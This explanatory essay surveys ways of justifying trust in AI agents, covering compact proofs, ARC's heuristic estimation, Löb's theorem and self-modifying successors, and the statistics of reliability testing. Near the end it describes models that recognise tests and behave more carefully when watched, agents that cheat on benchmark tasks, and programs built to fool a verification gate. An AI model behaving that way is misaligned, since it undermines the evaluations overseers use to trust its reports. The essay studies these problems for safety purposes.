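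There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Adding a fifth number to the input would require about 80 times as many operations.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do the task. Each network gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for every increase of 1, and then copies the number with the most weight. If the largest number is 12 and the next largest is 10, the 12 gets about 12 times as much weight as the 10. A proof that uses this explanation can cover many inputs in one step, but it has to allow for everything about the network that the explanation leaves out.

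| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Study each part of the network separately | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of what the parts do | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The proof with the fewest operations takes 16 times fewer again, but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. All three results are true of the same networks. If the file-clearer's maker could prove only that it is right 70% of the time, nobody would install it, even if it were in fact almost always right.

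Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof. They found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that more accurate understanding gave better results. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "structureless" error. Some of a network's internal computation looks like noise, and a proof must hold even if that noise combines in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of 0.01, up or down. If the directions are unrelated, most of the errors cancel out, and the total is typically around 0.1. But a proof must also cover the case where all 100 errors point the same way and the total is 1. In a network with many layers, these worst-case totals can grow until the proof establishes nothing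 useful.

### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to keep the reasoning from a network's structure but drop the worst-case assumption. Its heuristic arguments assume that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. They produce estimates, which a better argument can later overturn.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* has a simple example. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. Presuming that they are independent, one multiplies the probabilities:

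10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18

Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million random inputs in total, while waiting to see a catastrophe would take around 10^18. If someone examines the system and shows that the first two conditions always occur together, they count as one condition, and the estimated probability of catastrophe rises a millionfold, from 10^-18 to 10^-12.

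ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. A researcher at ARC illustrates this in a 2026 overview by asking how many numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Each such number scores +1, every other number scores −1, and the task is to estimate the average score. If we check 1,000 numbers and get 520 pluses and 480 minuses, the total is +40. Someone relying on the sample would estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that pluses and minuses are equally common and unrelated to each other. The remaining billion numbers are therefore still expected to total zero, and the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

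For most purposes this would be unreasonable. If a coin came up heads 1,000 times in a row, it would be foolish to keep expecting tails half the time. ARC answers that a pattern too strong to be a coincidence must have an explanation, and that the estimator should revise its estimate when it is given that explanation. ARC insists on this because training may produce a model that behaves well on every input its developers try and badly on some they don't. A thousand good results would then be misleading, but an estimate derived from the model's internal workings might not be.

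### ARC's results in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that for any type of network, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computing, if the estimator is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be as long as the network and make no sense to a human. ARC reported methods that were competitive with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating what fraction of a space satisfies a list of randomly chosen conditions. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general recipe, which is to alternate between doing one step of a calculation exactly and simplifying the result to keep it manageable.

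The most substantial result came in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied how to estimate the average output, over random inputs, of a basic type of neural network whose weights are random, as they are before training. People normally estimate this average by running the network many times.

A single unit of such a network shows how to avoid that. The unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If its inputs follow the standard bell curve, a formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate made by averaging its outputs on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

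ARC's method extends this to a whole network, one layer at a time. It tracks only the average of each unit's output, how much the outputs vary and how they vary together, and, if computing time allows, some finer measures of how far they depart from a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

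The advantage was larger for rare events, which matter most for safety. A million random runs are nearly useless for estimating the probability of something that happens once in 100 million. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method, using about the same amount of arithmetic, sometimes came within 30% of the right answer for events that rare.

The proof guarantees accuracy on average over randomly chosen weights, but someone could deliberately choose weights for which the method fails. The method performs worse as networks get deeper, and it often takes longer than sampling because ARC hasn't adapted it to run fast on real hardware. Above all, a network with random weights can't do anything useful, and training creates the kind of connections that the method leaves out. When Winer (2026) presented the work in September in *Mechanistic Understanding of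 Multilayer Perceptrons*, the result still applied only to untrained networks.

Evidence about trained networks is less encouraging. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's earlier experiments with small transformers, methods that used the networks' internal workings beat simple random sampling, but other methods that treated the networks as black boxes did better still.

A compact proof won't overstate a network's accuracy if its premises hold, but it may guarantee only 70% for a network that is right 99.92% of the time. A heuristic estimate can be much closer, but it can also be far too optimistic. For example, presuming that two reactor protection systems fail independently, when they tend to fail on the same demands, can make a joint failure look 100 times rarer than it is. Overstating reliability is the more dangerous mistake in a safety claim, so an engineer who relies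 on a heuristic estimate needs a separate reason to think that nobody has missed an important connection.

ARC hopes to supply the connections by watching a network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, because it doesn't expect to be able to recover them all afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from running it, and a network's weights might be just as unreadable. The ARC overview calls many of the ideas for this stage "half-baked" and says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. It adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign for the whole approach.

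## Whether an agent can justify trust in its own reasoning

Suppose the file-clearing agent deletes a file only after proving in some formal logic that the deletion is safe. It has written a faster successor that uses the same logic and follows the same rule, and it must decide whether to hand over the job. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an agent that acts only on proofs can't approve such a successor in the obvious way, even though both reason in the same way. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

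### Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Every proof can be encoded as a number, so PA can express claims about its own proofs. Write □φ for the sentence "φ has a proof in PA." As Levine states it, Löb's theorem is:

if PA proves (□φ → φ), then PA proves φ.

Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "If φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. For example, "If 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, then 0 = 1" means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

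The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "If L has a proof, then φ." Suppose PA proves □φ → φ.

1. If L has a proof, then so does the equivalent sentence "If L has a proof, then φ." PA can also check the proof of L, which gives it a proof of "L has a proof." Together these give a proof of φ. So □L → □φ.
2. By assumption □φ → φ, so □L → φ.
3. Step 2 is just what L says, so PA has proved L.
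4. Since L has a proof, PA can prove □L, and step 2 then gives φ.

The argument also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once they can express sentences like L, and proposes two alternatives that avoid this.

### The agent and its twin

To approve its successor, the agent might reason as follows:

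1. The successor deletes a file only if it has a proof that the deletion is safe.
2. If there is a proof that a deletion is safe, the deletion is safe.
3. So every deletion the successor makes is safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line is □φ → φ, where φ is "Deleting this file is safe." By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that line for a given file only if it can already prove that deleting it is safe. If the agent could prove the line for every file, it could prove that every deletion is safe, including the deletion of files that running programs need. Adding the line as an axiom for all statements would let the agent prove anything.

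The obstacle arises when the agent has to approve in advance proofs that nobody has found yet. It can still accept a proof it has seen. The successor could submit each proof for the agent to check and draw the conclusion itself, but then the successor's faster code would have to wait for the agent's slower code. A comment in *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* distinguishes this obstacle from the complaint that a proof requirement blocks some safe changes.

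One way to avoid the problem is to limit which parts of its code the agent may rewrite, an option Nik Weaver considers in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. If the proof checker and the rule against unproved deletions never change, the agent can replace the rest of its code freely. The agent's designers can trust the checker for reasons the agent lacks, such as other people's experience with it. But the agent can't repair a fault in the checker.

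### Successors with weaker logics

A stronger logic can be used to prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T+1 be the logic T with the added axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same axiom about T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+3 can approve a successor that uses T+2, which can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. The agent that uses T can't approve a successor this way.

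Starting at a higher level allows more handovers, so an agent that expects to change itself a billion times could start with T+1,000,000,000. It could also start with a logic that combines T+1, T+2 and all the other finite levels, but its first successor would have to use T+n for some particular n, and the countdown would begin there. The levels can be extended further past infinity, but every countdown from an infinite level still ends after finitely many steps.

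Each successor can also prove less than the one before. For example, consider a sequence that starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the second changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The numbers usually become enormous, but they always reach 0 eventually. PA can prove this for each starting number separately, but not for all of them in one theorem. A logic that adds trust in PA can prove the general theorem, because it can show that PA proves every case and conclude that they are all true.

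A file-clearer is unlikely to need that theorem, so a long enough chain may be all its designers want. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers made a similar suggestion about MIRI's work. Soares replied that finite chains help in a sense, but that MIRI's problem wasn't a refusal to pick a big number for arithmetical agents it planned to build. He regarded the obstacle as a symptom of something missing from the best existing models of abstract reasoning, which can't handle reasoning about themselves.

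### Successors with logics as strong

Weaver describes two constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper as endless sequences of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

In one construction, an agent using the nth logic in a sequence trusts the next logic only if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. The agent can check this condition for any particular number, so it can always approve its successor. It can't prove the condition for all numbers at once, and this blocks the argument that would make the logic inconsistent. But the logic proves that ZF contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. Most designers would be reluctant to give an agent a logic with a theorem they think is false, even if the theorem has nothing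 to do with the agent's task.

The other construction, Benya Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", adds an unspecified whole number κ to the logic that all the agents share. When κ is above 0, the agent may conclude that a statement holds for κ − 1 if there is a proof that it holds for κ. So if the successor proves that a change is safe for κ nights, the agent concludes that it is safe for κ − 1 nights. The rule does nothing when κ is 0, and if it is consistent for one value of κ, it is also consistent for the next. The designers can therefore see from outside that, for any number of nights they choose, the agents are safe. It is much less clear what κ would mean to the agent.

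Fallenstein and Soares presented a related method, "model polymorphism", at a conference in 2014, and a later project implemented it in the proof assistant HOL. One reviewer objected that the project hadn't tried the method on a program that updates itself and didn't seem to have a working proof checker inside HOL. Soares agreed and reported slow progress on the next stage.

Some ways of relaxing the restriction on self-trust lead to endless procrastination. Suppose an agent must eventually clear a folder, but may leave the job for tomorrow if it can prove that some later version of itself will do it. If every version follows this rule and trusts the next one's proofs, each can conclude that the folder will be cleared later, and none ever clears it.

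### Whether trust has to be a theorem

Some critics think the obstacle comes from requiring the agent to prove that its own logic can be trusted. Anyone who uses a logic already relies on its theorems being true of the world, which the logic itself doesn't prove. People accept new proofs in arithmetic, for example, without first proving that arithmetic is consistent. On this view, the agent can accept any valid proof in its logic, whoever finds it, without a theorem that justifies doing so.

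This is convincing when the agent only delegates the search for proofs, but less so when the successor will have to approve successors of its own. The designers must write the agent's reliance on its logic T into its program. If they add the rule "Treat whatever T proves as true," the agent in effect uses T+1. It can then trust a successor that relies only on T, but that successor needs the same extra rule to approve the agent after it, and nothing in the first agent's program justifies trusting that rule. If the designers extend the rule to cover proofs that use it, Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged logic. The critics are right that trust can be reasonable without proof, but they still need to describe an agent that uses such trust to approve its successors and remains consistent.

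Abram Demski, who has worked on these problems for years, has lost interest in solving them through Löb's theorem. In a discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, he argues that results about probabilities can be strong enough and lead to solutions that look less suspicious. He would also rather prove safety properties of the whole system than require a proof that each action is safe.

### A logic that knows its own probabilities

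Paul Christiano and co-authors, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, proved in 2013 that probabilities can do something that truth can't. No consistent logic of the usual kind can define which of its own sentences are true. But one can give a probability P to every sentence in a language, including sentences about P, so that P obeys the rules of probability and, for all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

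If P assigns a claim a probability of 0.97, for instance, then it assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between 0.96 and 0.98, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.9699 and 0.9701. The same holds for any margin of error above zero.

The remaining error matters for sentences like G, which states that P(G) < 1. If P(G) were below 1, then by the rule P would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) < 1. That statement is G, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. Therefore P(G) is 1, and P assigns probability 1 to the false statement that P(G) < 1. But P also assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is above 0.999999, and likewise for any other number below 1, so the error is smaller than any positive number.

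The rule holds when we look at P from outside. An agent that uses P to assess a successor with the same probabilities would want P itself to give some credence to the rule, stated for all sentences at once, and to its own obedience to the rules of probability. These are called the inner reflection principle and coherence. P can't give the two together any probability above zero, not even one in a trillion:

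1. Suppose both hold and P(G) < 1.
2. By the inner reflection principle, P("P(G) < 1") = 1.
3. The quoted sentence is equivalent to G, so by coherence P(G) = 1, which contradicts the first step.
4. So the two principles together imply that P(G) = 1. But P is certain that P(G) < 1, so it gives probability 0 to P(G) = 1, and also to anything that implies it.

The agent can't learn to trust the principles either, because conditioning on evidence never raises a probability of 0. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) reaches a similar result with weaker assumptions. It shows that a minimal theory of probabilities about probabilities becomes inconsistent if one adds the principle that when a statement has probability 1, the claim that it does also has probability 1.

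The proof doesn't rule out a version of the inner principle limited to sentences that never mention P. But that version would leave out many claims about the successor's behaviour, because what the successor does depends on its probabilities. The limit therefore matters even to an agent that cares about files and not about sentences like G.

### Trusting tomorrow's prices

A logical inductor, which prices unproved statements so that no efficient trader can exploit it, does better because its self-knowledge only has to be approximate and improve over time. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), it learns any pattern in its own prices that can be written down efficiently. It also handles liar sentences. Suppose a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 tomorrow morning you will give this claim a probability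 below 80%." If your probability will clearly be below 80%, the claim is true and you should raise it, but if it will clearly be above 80%, the claim is false and you should lower it. Over an endless series of such claims, a logical inductor's prices approach 80%.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a self-trust theorem. For large enough n, the prices on day n approximately satisfy:

price of "φ is true, and its later price is above p" ≥ p × price of "φ's later price is above p"

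Suppose the inductor gives a 50% chance that, a year from now, it will price "The new code deletes no marked file" above 0.9. Today's price for the claim being both true and later priced above 0.9 should then be at least about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. So if the inductor learned only that the later price would be above 0.9, it would have about 90% confidence in the claim. If today's price for such combinations were regularly lower than this, a trader could profit by buying early and selling after the price rose. The theorem blurs the 0.9 threshold slightly because a liar sentence could make the result fail at a sharp one.

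Löb's theorem rules out this kind of trust for an agent that relies on proof. The inductor can rely on its later conclusions without knowing what they will be. But this guarantee, like the inductor's others, doesn't specify when it will begin to hold, so the agent can't use it to justify a handover tonight.

The theorem also doesn't determine what an agent should do. To choose between the old code and the new, the agent has to compare what would happen with each. It will see the results of only one choice, so it may never correct a mistaken estimate of the other. And the theorem is about an inductor's own later prices, while a real successor may learn by a different method. *Abram Demski*, a page about his work from the research programme MATS, describes a version of this problem with two inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI, and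 Demski wants to know when the first should trust the second.

### Relying on a track record

Christiano doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter much for practical AI. The Open Philanthropy reviewer who expected probabilistic reasoners to avoid the obstacle also doubted it, at least for agents that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. People trust their arithmetic largely because it has worked before. The file-clearer could likewise compare its past conclusions with what happened. If 9,990 of 10,000 were right, it could expect a successor that reasons the same way to do about as well on similar questions. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the agent never claims that everything it concludes is true.

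Soares agreed with most of this but denied that using heuristics makes the problem irrelevant. He argued that a heuristic that approximates a faulty method will probably share its faults, and that "Diagonalization isn't specific to logic-based systems". Diagonalization here means building a case that depends on a judge's verdict and makes that verdict wrong.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that any automatic gate that always accepts or rejects a proposed program will misjudge at least one. That program runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. This is true whether the gate uses proofs, statistics or learned judgement. Randomness doesn't help. If a gate that tossed coins had at most a one-in-three chance of error on every proposal, a program without randomness could work through all the possible tosses, take the more likely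 verdict and always be right, which the first argument rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the misjudged program harder to write, but the program still exists.

Soares is right that the difficulty extends beyond proof. But most of these traps work only against gates that must judge what a program does however long it runs. If a program counts as good only when it finishes within a minute, and the gate takes longer than a minute, the program can't run the gate and still finish in time. The theorem also doesn't cover a gate that consults a person. A track record could therefore be good enough for ordinary proposals, though less so for proposals from an agent that has learned to predict the gate.

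An agent's test score can also rise while it loses abilities, without any trick. *The Self-Improvement Problem* gives the example of an agent that can do 100 tasks, but too slowly to pass any of them within the test's time limit. Each update makes it fast at one more task and unable to do another. After 50 updates, its score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks it can do has fallen from 100 to 50. The paper suggests occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

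Cai and colleagues show that a real first improvement does not guarantee another. They construct two cases with the same initial agent, the same tests and the same improved successor. The successor can find a further improvement in one case but never does in the other. The designers cannot tell the two cases apart by anything they could measure at the first step, unless they know something about how later updates work.

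### A system that is safe, trusted and general

A theorem from 2025 appears to set a broader limit. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe, for whatever reason.
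- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest case, the system must decide whether a certain program always stops. The program runs the system on this same question, then loops forever if the system outputs yes and stops at once otherwise. A safe system can't output yes, because that answer would be false, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that the system is safe can prove this in a few lines, but the system itself can never output the right answer.

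The human proof assumes that the system is safe. Giving the system the same assumption wouldn't help, because if it used the assumption to answer yes, the program would run forever. The system may have every insight that people have, but its own answer changes the facts. People can be in that position too. If someone asks "Will you answer no to this question?", you can't give a correct yes-or-no answer, though a bystander can predict that you will stay silent. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior, and they recognise that a new system could solve the first one's problem but would face another of its own.

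The argument depends heavily on its definition of AGI, which excludes a system if there is even one provably solvable problem it can never solve. A system could fail only on such problems and still be more capable than any person at everything else.

Degrees of confidence don't remove the limit. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems whose stated probabilities must be within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system that always finishes, they construct a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but the system must always decline to answer when asked about it.

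An engineer could have a verifier reject any program that calls the verifier, with little loss for most software. This rule would not work for a successor that has to approve changes to itself, because the successor must contain its own verifier.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but a real agent has to stop searching at some point. Levine's survey therefore lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of φ might need if the shortest proof of □φ → φ has k symbols. The argument for Löb's theorem has only a few steps, so a length limit probably won't protect an agent that takes full self-trust as an axiom. But nobody has worked out the minimum number of symbols for a standard logic.

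Löb's theorem can help agents rely on each other. Suppose two programs each cooperate exactly when they can prove that the other will. Let φ be the sentence "Both cooperate." If a proof of φ exists, both programs find it and cooperate. So □φ → φ is provable, and Löb's theorem yields a proof of φ. Self-trust works here because finding the proof makes both programs cooperate, so φ is true. By contrast, finding a proof that a file is safe to delete doesn't affect whether the file is needed.

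An explicit answer to Levine's problem would help show how long two such programs need to search. Earlier work assumed that checking a proof inside the logic takes a proof of proportional length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem that the length of the checking proof grows no faster than some fixed power of the original proof's length. It shows that this bound suffices for two copies of such a program to cooperate if their search limit is high enough, but the bound doesn't by itself determine the lowest limit that works.

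### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Researchers call an agent design "tiling" if agents built that way would choose to keep its important properties when they modify themselves. An agent that uses updateless decision theory decides what to do in each situation according to the beliefs it started with. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, modifying itself never has a higher expected value for such an agent than its best other option, so it has no reason to abandon its way of deciding.

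One of the assumptions, logical omniscience, removes much of the original difficulty, because an agent that already knows every consequence of its beliefs gains nothing from a successor that can reason further. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript posted online, tries to replace this assumption with conditions on a logical inductor. It argues that any advantage the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over time.

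Even if the argument is correct, a low average loss doesn't rule out serious mistakes. An agent could make a bad change on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on forever, and its average loss per day would still approach zero. The manuscript can drop another assumption if the agent must explore its environment to find the best choices. An agent that chooses its own successors would then presumably have to install code it doesn't expect to work well sometimes.

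## How high a degree of support testing can earn

An operator who has no proof that new code is safe can still run it many times and count the failures. The lower the failure rate she wants to claim, the more runs without a failure she needs, and for the lowest rates she needs too many to be practical.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose the engineer wants to show that the file-clearing agent deletes a needed file in at most one run in a thousand. She plans to run it n times and accept the claim only if every run is clean. An agent with failure rate p has a chance of (1 − p)^n of passing. She wants any agent that fails more often than one run in a thousand to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so she needs

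0.999^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes 2,995 runs without a failure. For a small failure rate p, the number needed is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

At one run a night, 2,995 runs take more than eight years and 300,000 take more than 800 years. If she decides in advance to tolerate one failure, she needs about 4,740 runs for the one-in-a-thousand claim. If she repairs the agent after a failure, she has to start counting again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

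Statisticians call such a result a claim with 95% confidence, but this doesn't mean the claim has a 95% probability of being true. Suppose developers submit 1,000 agents, of which 10 never fail and 990 fail slightly more often than one run in a thousand. All 10 good agents will pass, and so will about 49 of the others. Most of the agents that pass therefore fall short of the standard.

### An even chance of as many clean runs again

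To get a probability, the engineer needs a prior. Suppose she starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that the next is clean is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by the same rule as for the coin of unknown bias. If it is clean, the chance for the run after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. The chance of another n clean runs is the product of these fractions, in which nearly everything cancels:

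(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × 2n/(2n + 1) = (n + 1)/(2n + 1)

After n clean runs, the chance that the next n runs will also be clean is only slightly more than one half, however large n is. After 2,995 clean nightly runs, the chance that tonight's run fails is about one in 3,000 and the chance of a clean year is about 89%, but the chance of another 2,995 clean runs is about 50%.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same result for hours of operation in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, someone with no other information should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

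An engineer usually knows something about her agent, so a uniform prior may be too pessimistic. But if a prior is optimistic enough to change the result, the test adds little support. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours and is willing to test for only 1,000. In the simplest version of their formula, each failure-free hour of testing adds one hour to the period that has an even chance of passing without failure. The tester must therefore have believed, before the test began, that there was an even chance of 999,000 failure-free hours.

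### Rates beyond the reach of testing

A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, even at that rate, a system used in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. With one copy of the system, the first failure would take on average more than 1.1 million years to appear. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

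Engineers have tried to shorten the test by repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target once engineers had removed 23 faults, but testing would take about 340,000 years to reveal the last of them. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later repairs bring smaller gains. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, making the average time between failures 3.6 times as long took nearly 12 times as much testing.

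Another idea is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion executions. But nobody can confirm independence at such low rates by testing. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, yet the system would fail more than 300 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

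Littlewood and Strigini also considered the record of the people and methods behind a program. If all ten systems produced by a method have been sufficiently reliable, the uniform prior gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of being sufficiently reliable too. That helps, but it is far below the confidence an aircraft needs. They concluded that a program might meet the aviation target, but that nobody could establish this until the program had been in use for a very long time.

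Later readers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny this and say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

The limit is much less severe for a system that acts rarely and is quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to even the aviation target would take about 1.3 years. The file-clearer acts once a night. If simulating a night takes a minute and the engineer has 100 computers, she can finish 300,000 runs in 50 hours. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, faster computers have made such testing feasible, but it is then uncertain whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that judges each result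 is correct.

### Whether the runs count

The figure of 2,995 holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work, and if the tester can recognise a failure. All three conditions are harder to meet with AI agents.

If an agent is deterministic, 2,995 runs on the same disk with the same index provide no more evidence than one run. An agent built on a language model, however, can behave differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, setting the models' randomness to zero where they could. Results still varied, perhaps partly because rounding can change with how busy the server is.

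Repeated runs of one task aren't independent either, because they share its difficulty. GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, has 165 tasks. An agent that succeeded in all 825 runs would appear to support a failure rate below 0.4%. But if the task alone determines the outcome, there are only 165 independent trials, which support a rate below 1.8%. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service and had 26 usable tasks, which would support a rate below about 11%. Even a perfect score on either benchmark couldn't support a claim of one failure in a thousand.

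The tests must also resemble deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must draw cases at random from an accurate description of how people will use the system and rule out effects that build up over time. Even a perfectly representative sample gives little protection against an attacker who searches for rare failures.

An AI model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that models can come to recognise tests more often during training. Suppose an agent is careful whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Of 3,000 runs without a failure, only 300 show how it behaves in real use, which supports a failure rate below 1% rather than 0.1%. If further training raises recognition to 99%, only 30 informative runs remain, and they support a rate below about 10%,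 although the test log looks the same. The tester can't reliably pick out the informative runs, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. One remedy is to build tests from records of real work, which give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

Finally, the tester needs a clear criterion of failure. If her checking program detects only half of the wrongful deletions, she needs 5,990 clean runs instead of 2,995. A checker can also mark correct work as wrong, which makes a good agent look bad. Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues found mistakes, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those 26, the agents' confidence matched their results much better, since an agent that is right but marked wrong looks overconfident.

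Cheating makes the criterion even harder to define. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gave three values in 2026 for the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, depending on how METR scored cheating. Suppose an agent honestly completes 60 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 75% if the tester leaves out the tasks on which it cheated. Counting cheating as failure seems most sensible for a safety claim, because an agent that cheats on a test may also ignore instructions at work.

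### How reliable tested agents have been

The February 2026 version of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from late 2025. It measures four dimensions of reliability, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources. Scores for having the same outcome ranged from 30% to 75%.
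- **Robustness** is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Most models handled the technical problems well, but many did worse when only the wording changed.
- **Predictability** is whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate and distinguishes its successes from its failures.
- **Safety** is how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

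The consistency score measures whether an agent gets the same result each time, not how often it succeeds. A task gets full marks if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and no credit if the results are mixed, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. Consistent failure gets full marks by design, because people can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The small overall gain in reliability came mostly from τ-bench, and reliability barely improved on GAIA. The tests used one set of surrounding software for each benchmark, so the same models might do better or worse in other products.

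Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that accuracy in unsupervised, high-stakes work would have to reach "3-5 nines" (99.9% to 99.999%) before reliability stopped being a concern. Supporting those two rates takes 2,995 and about 300,000 clean runs, respectively. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. They acknowledge that they may be wrong, and note that a straight line through their results would reach 100% reliability in three years.

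The range is their judgement, and the right target depends on how often an agent acts and how serious a mistake would be. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day with 99.9% accuracy will get about one wrong every day. For an agent that drafts one letter a week, 99.9% would be more than enough.

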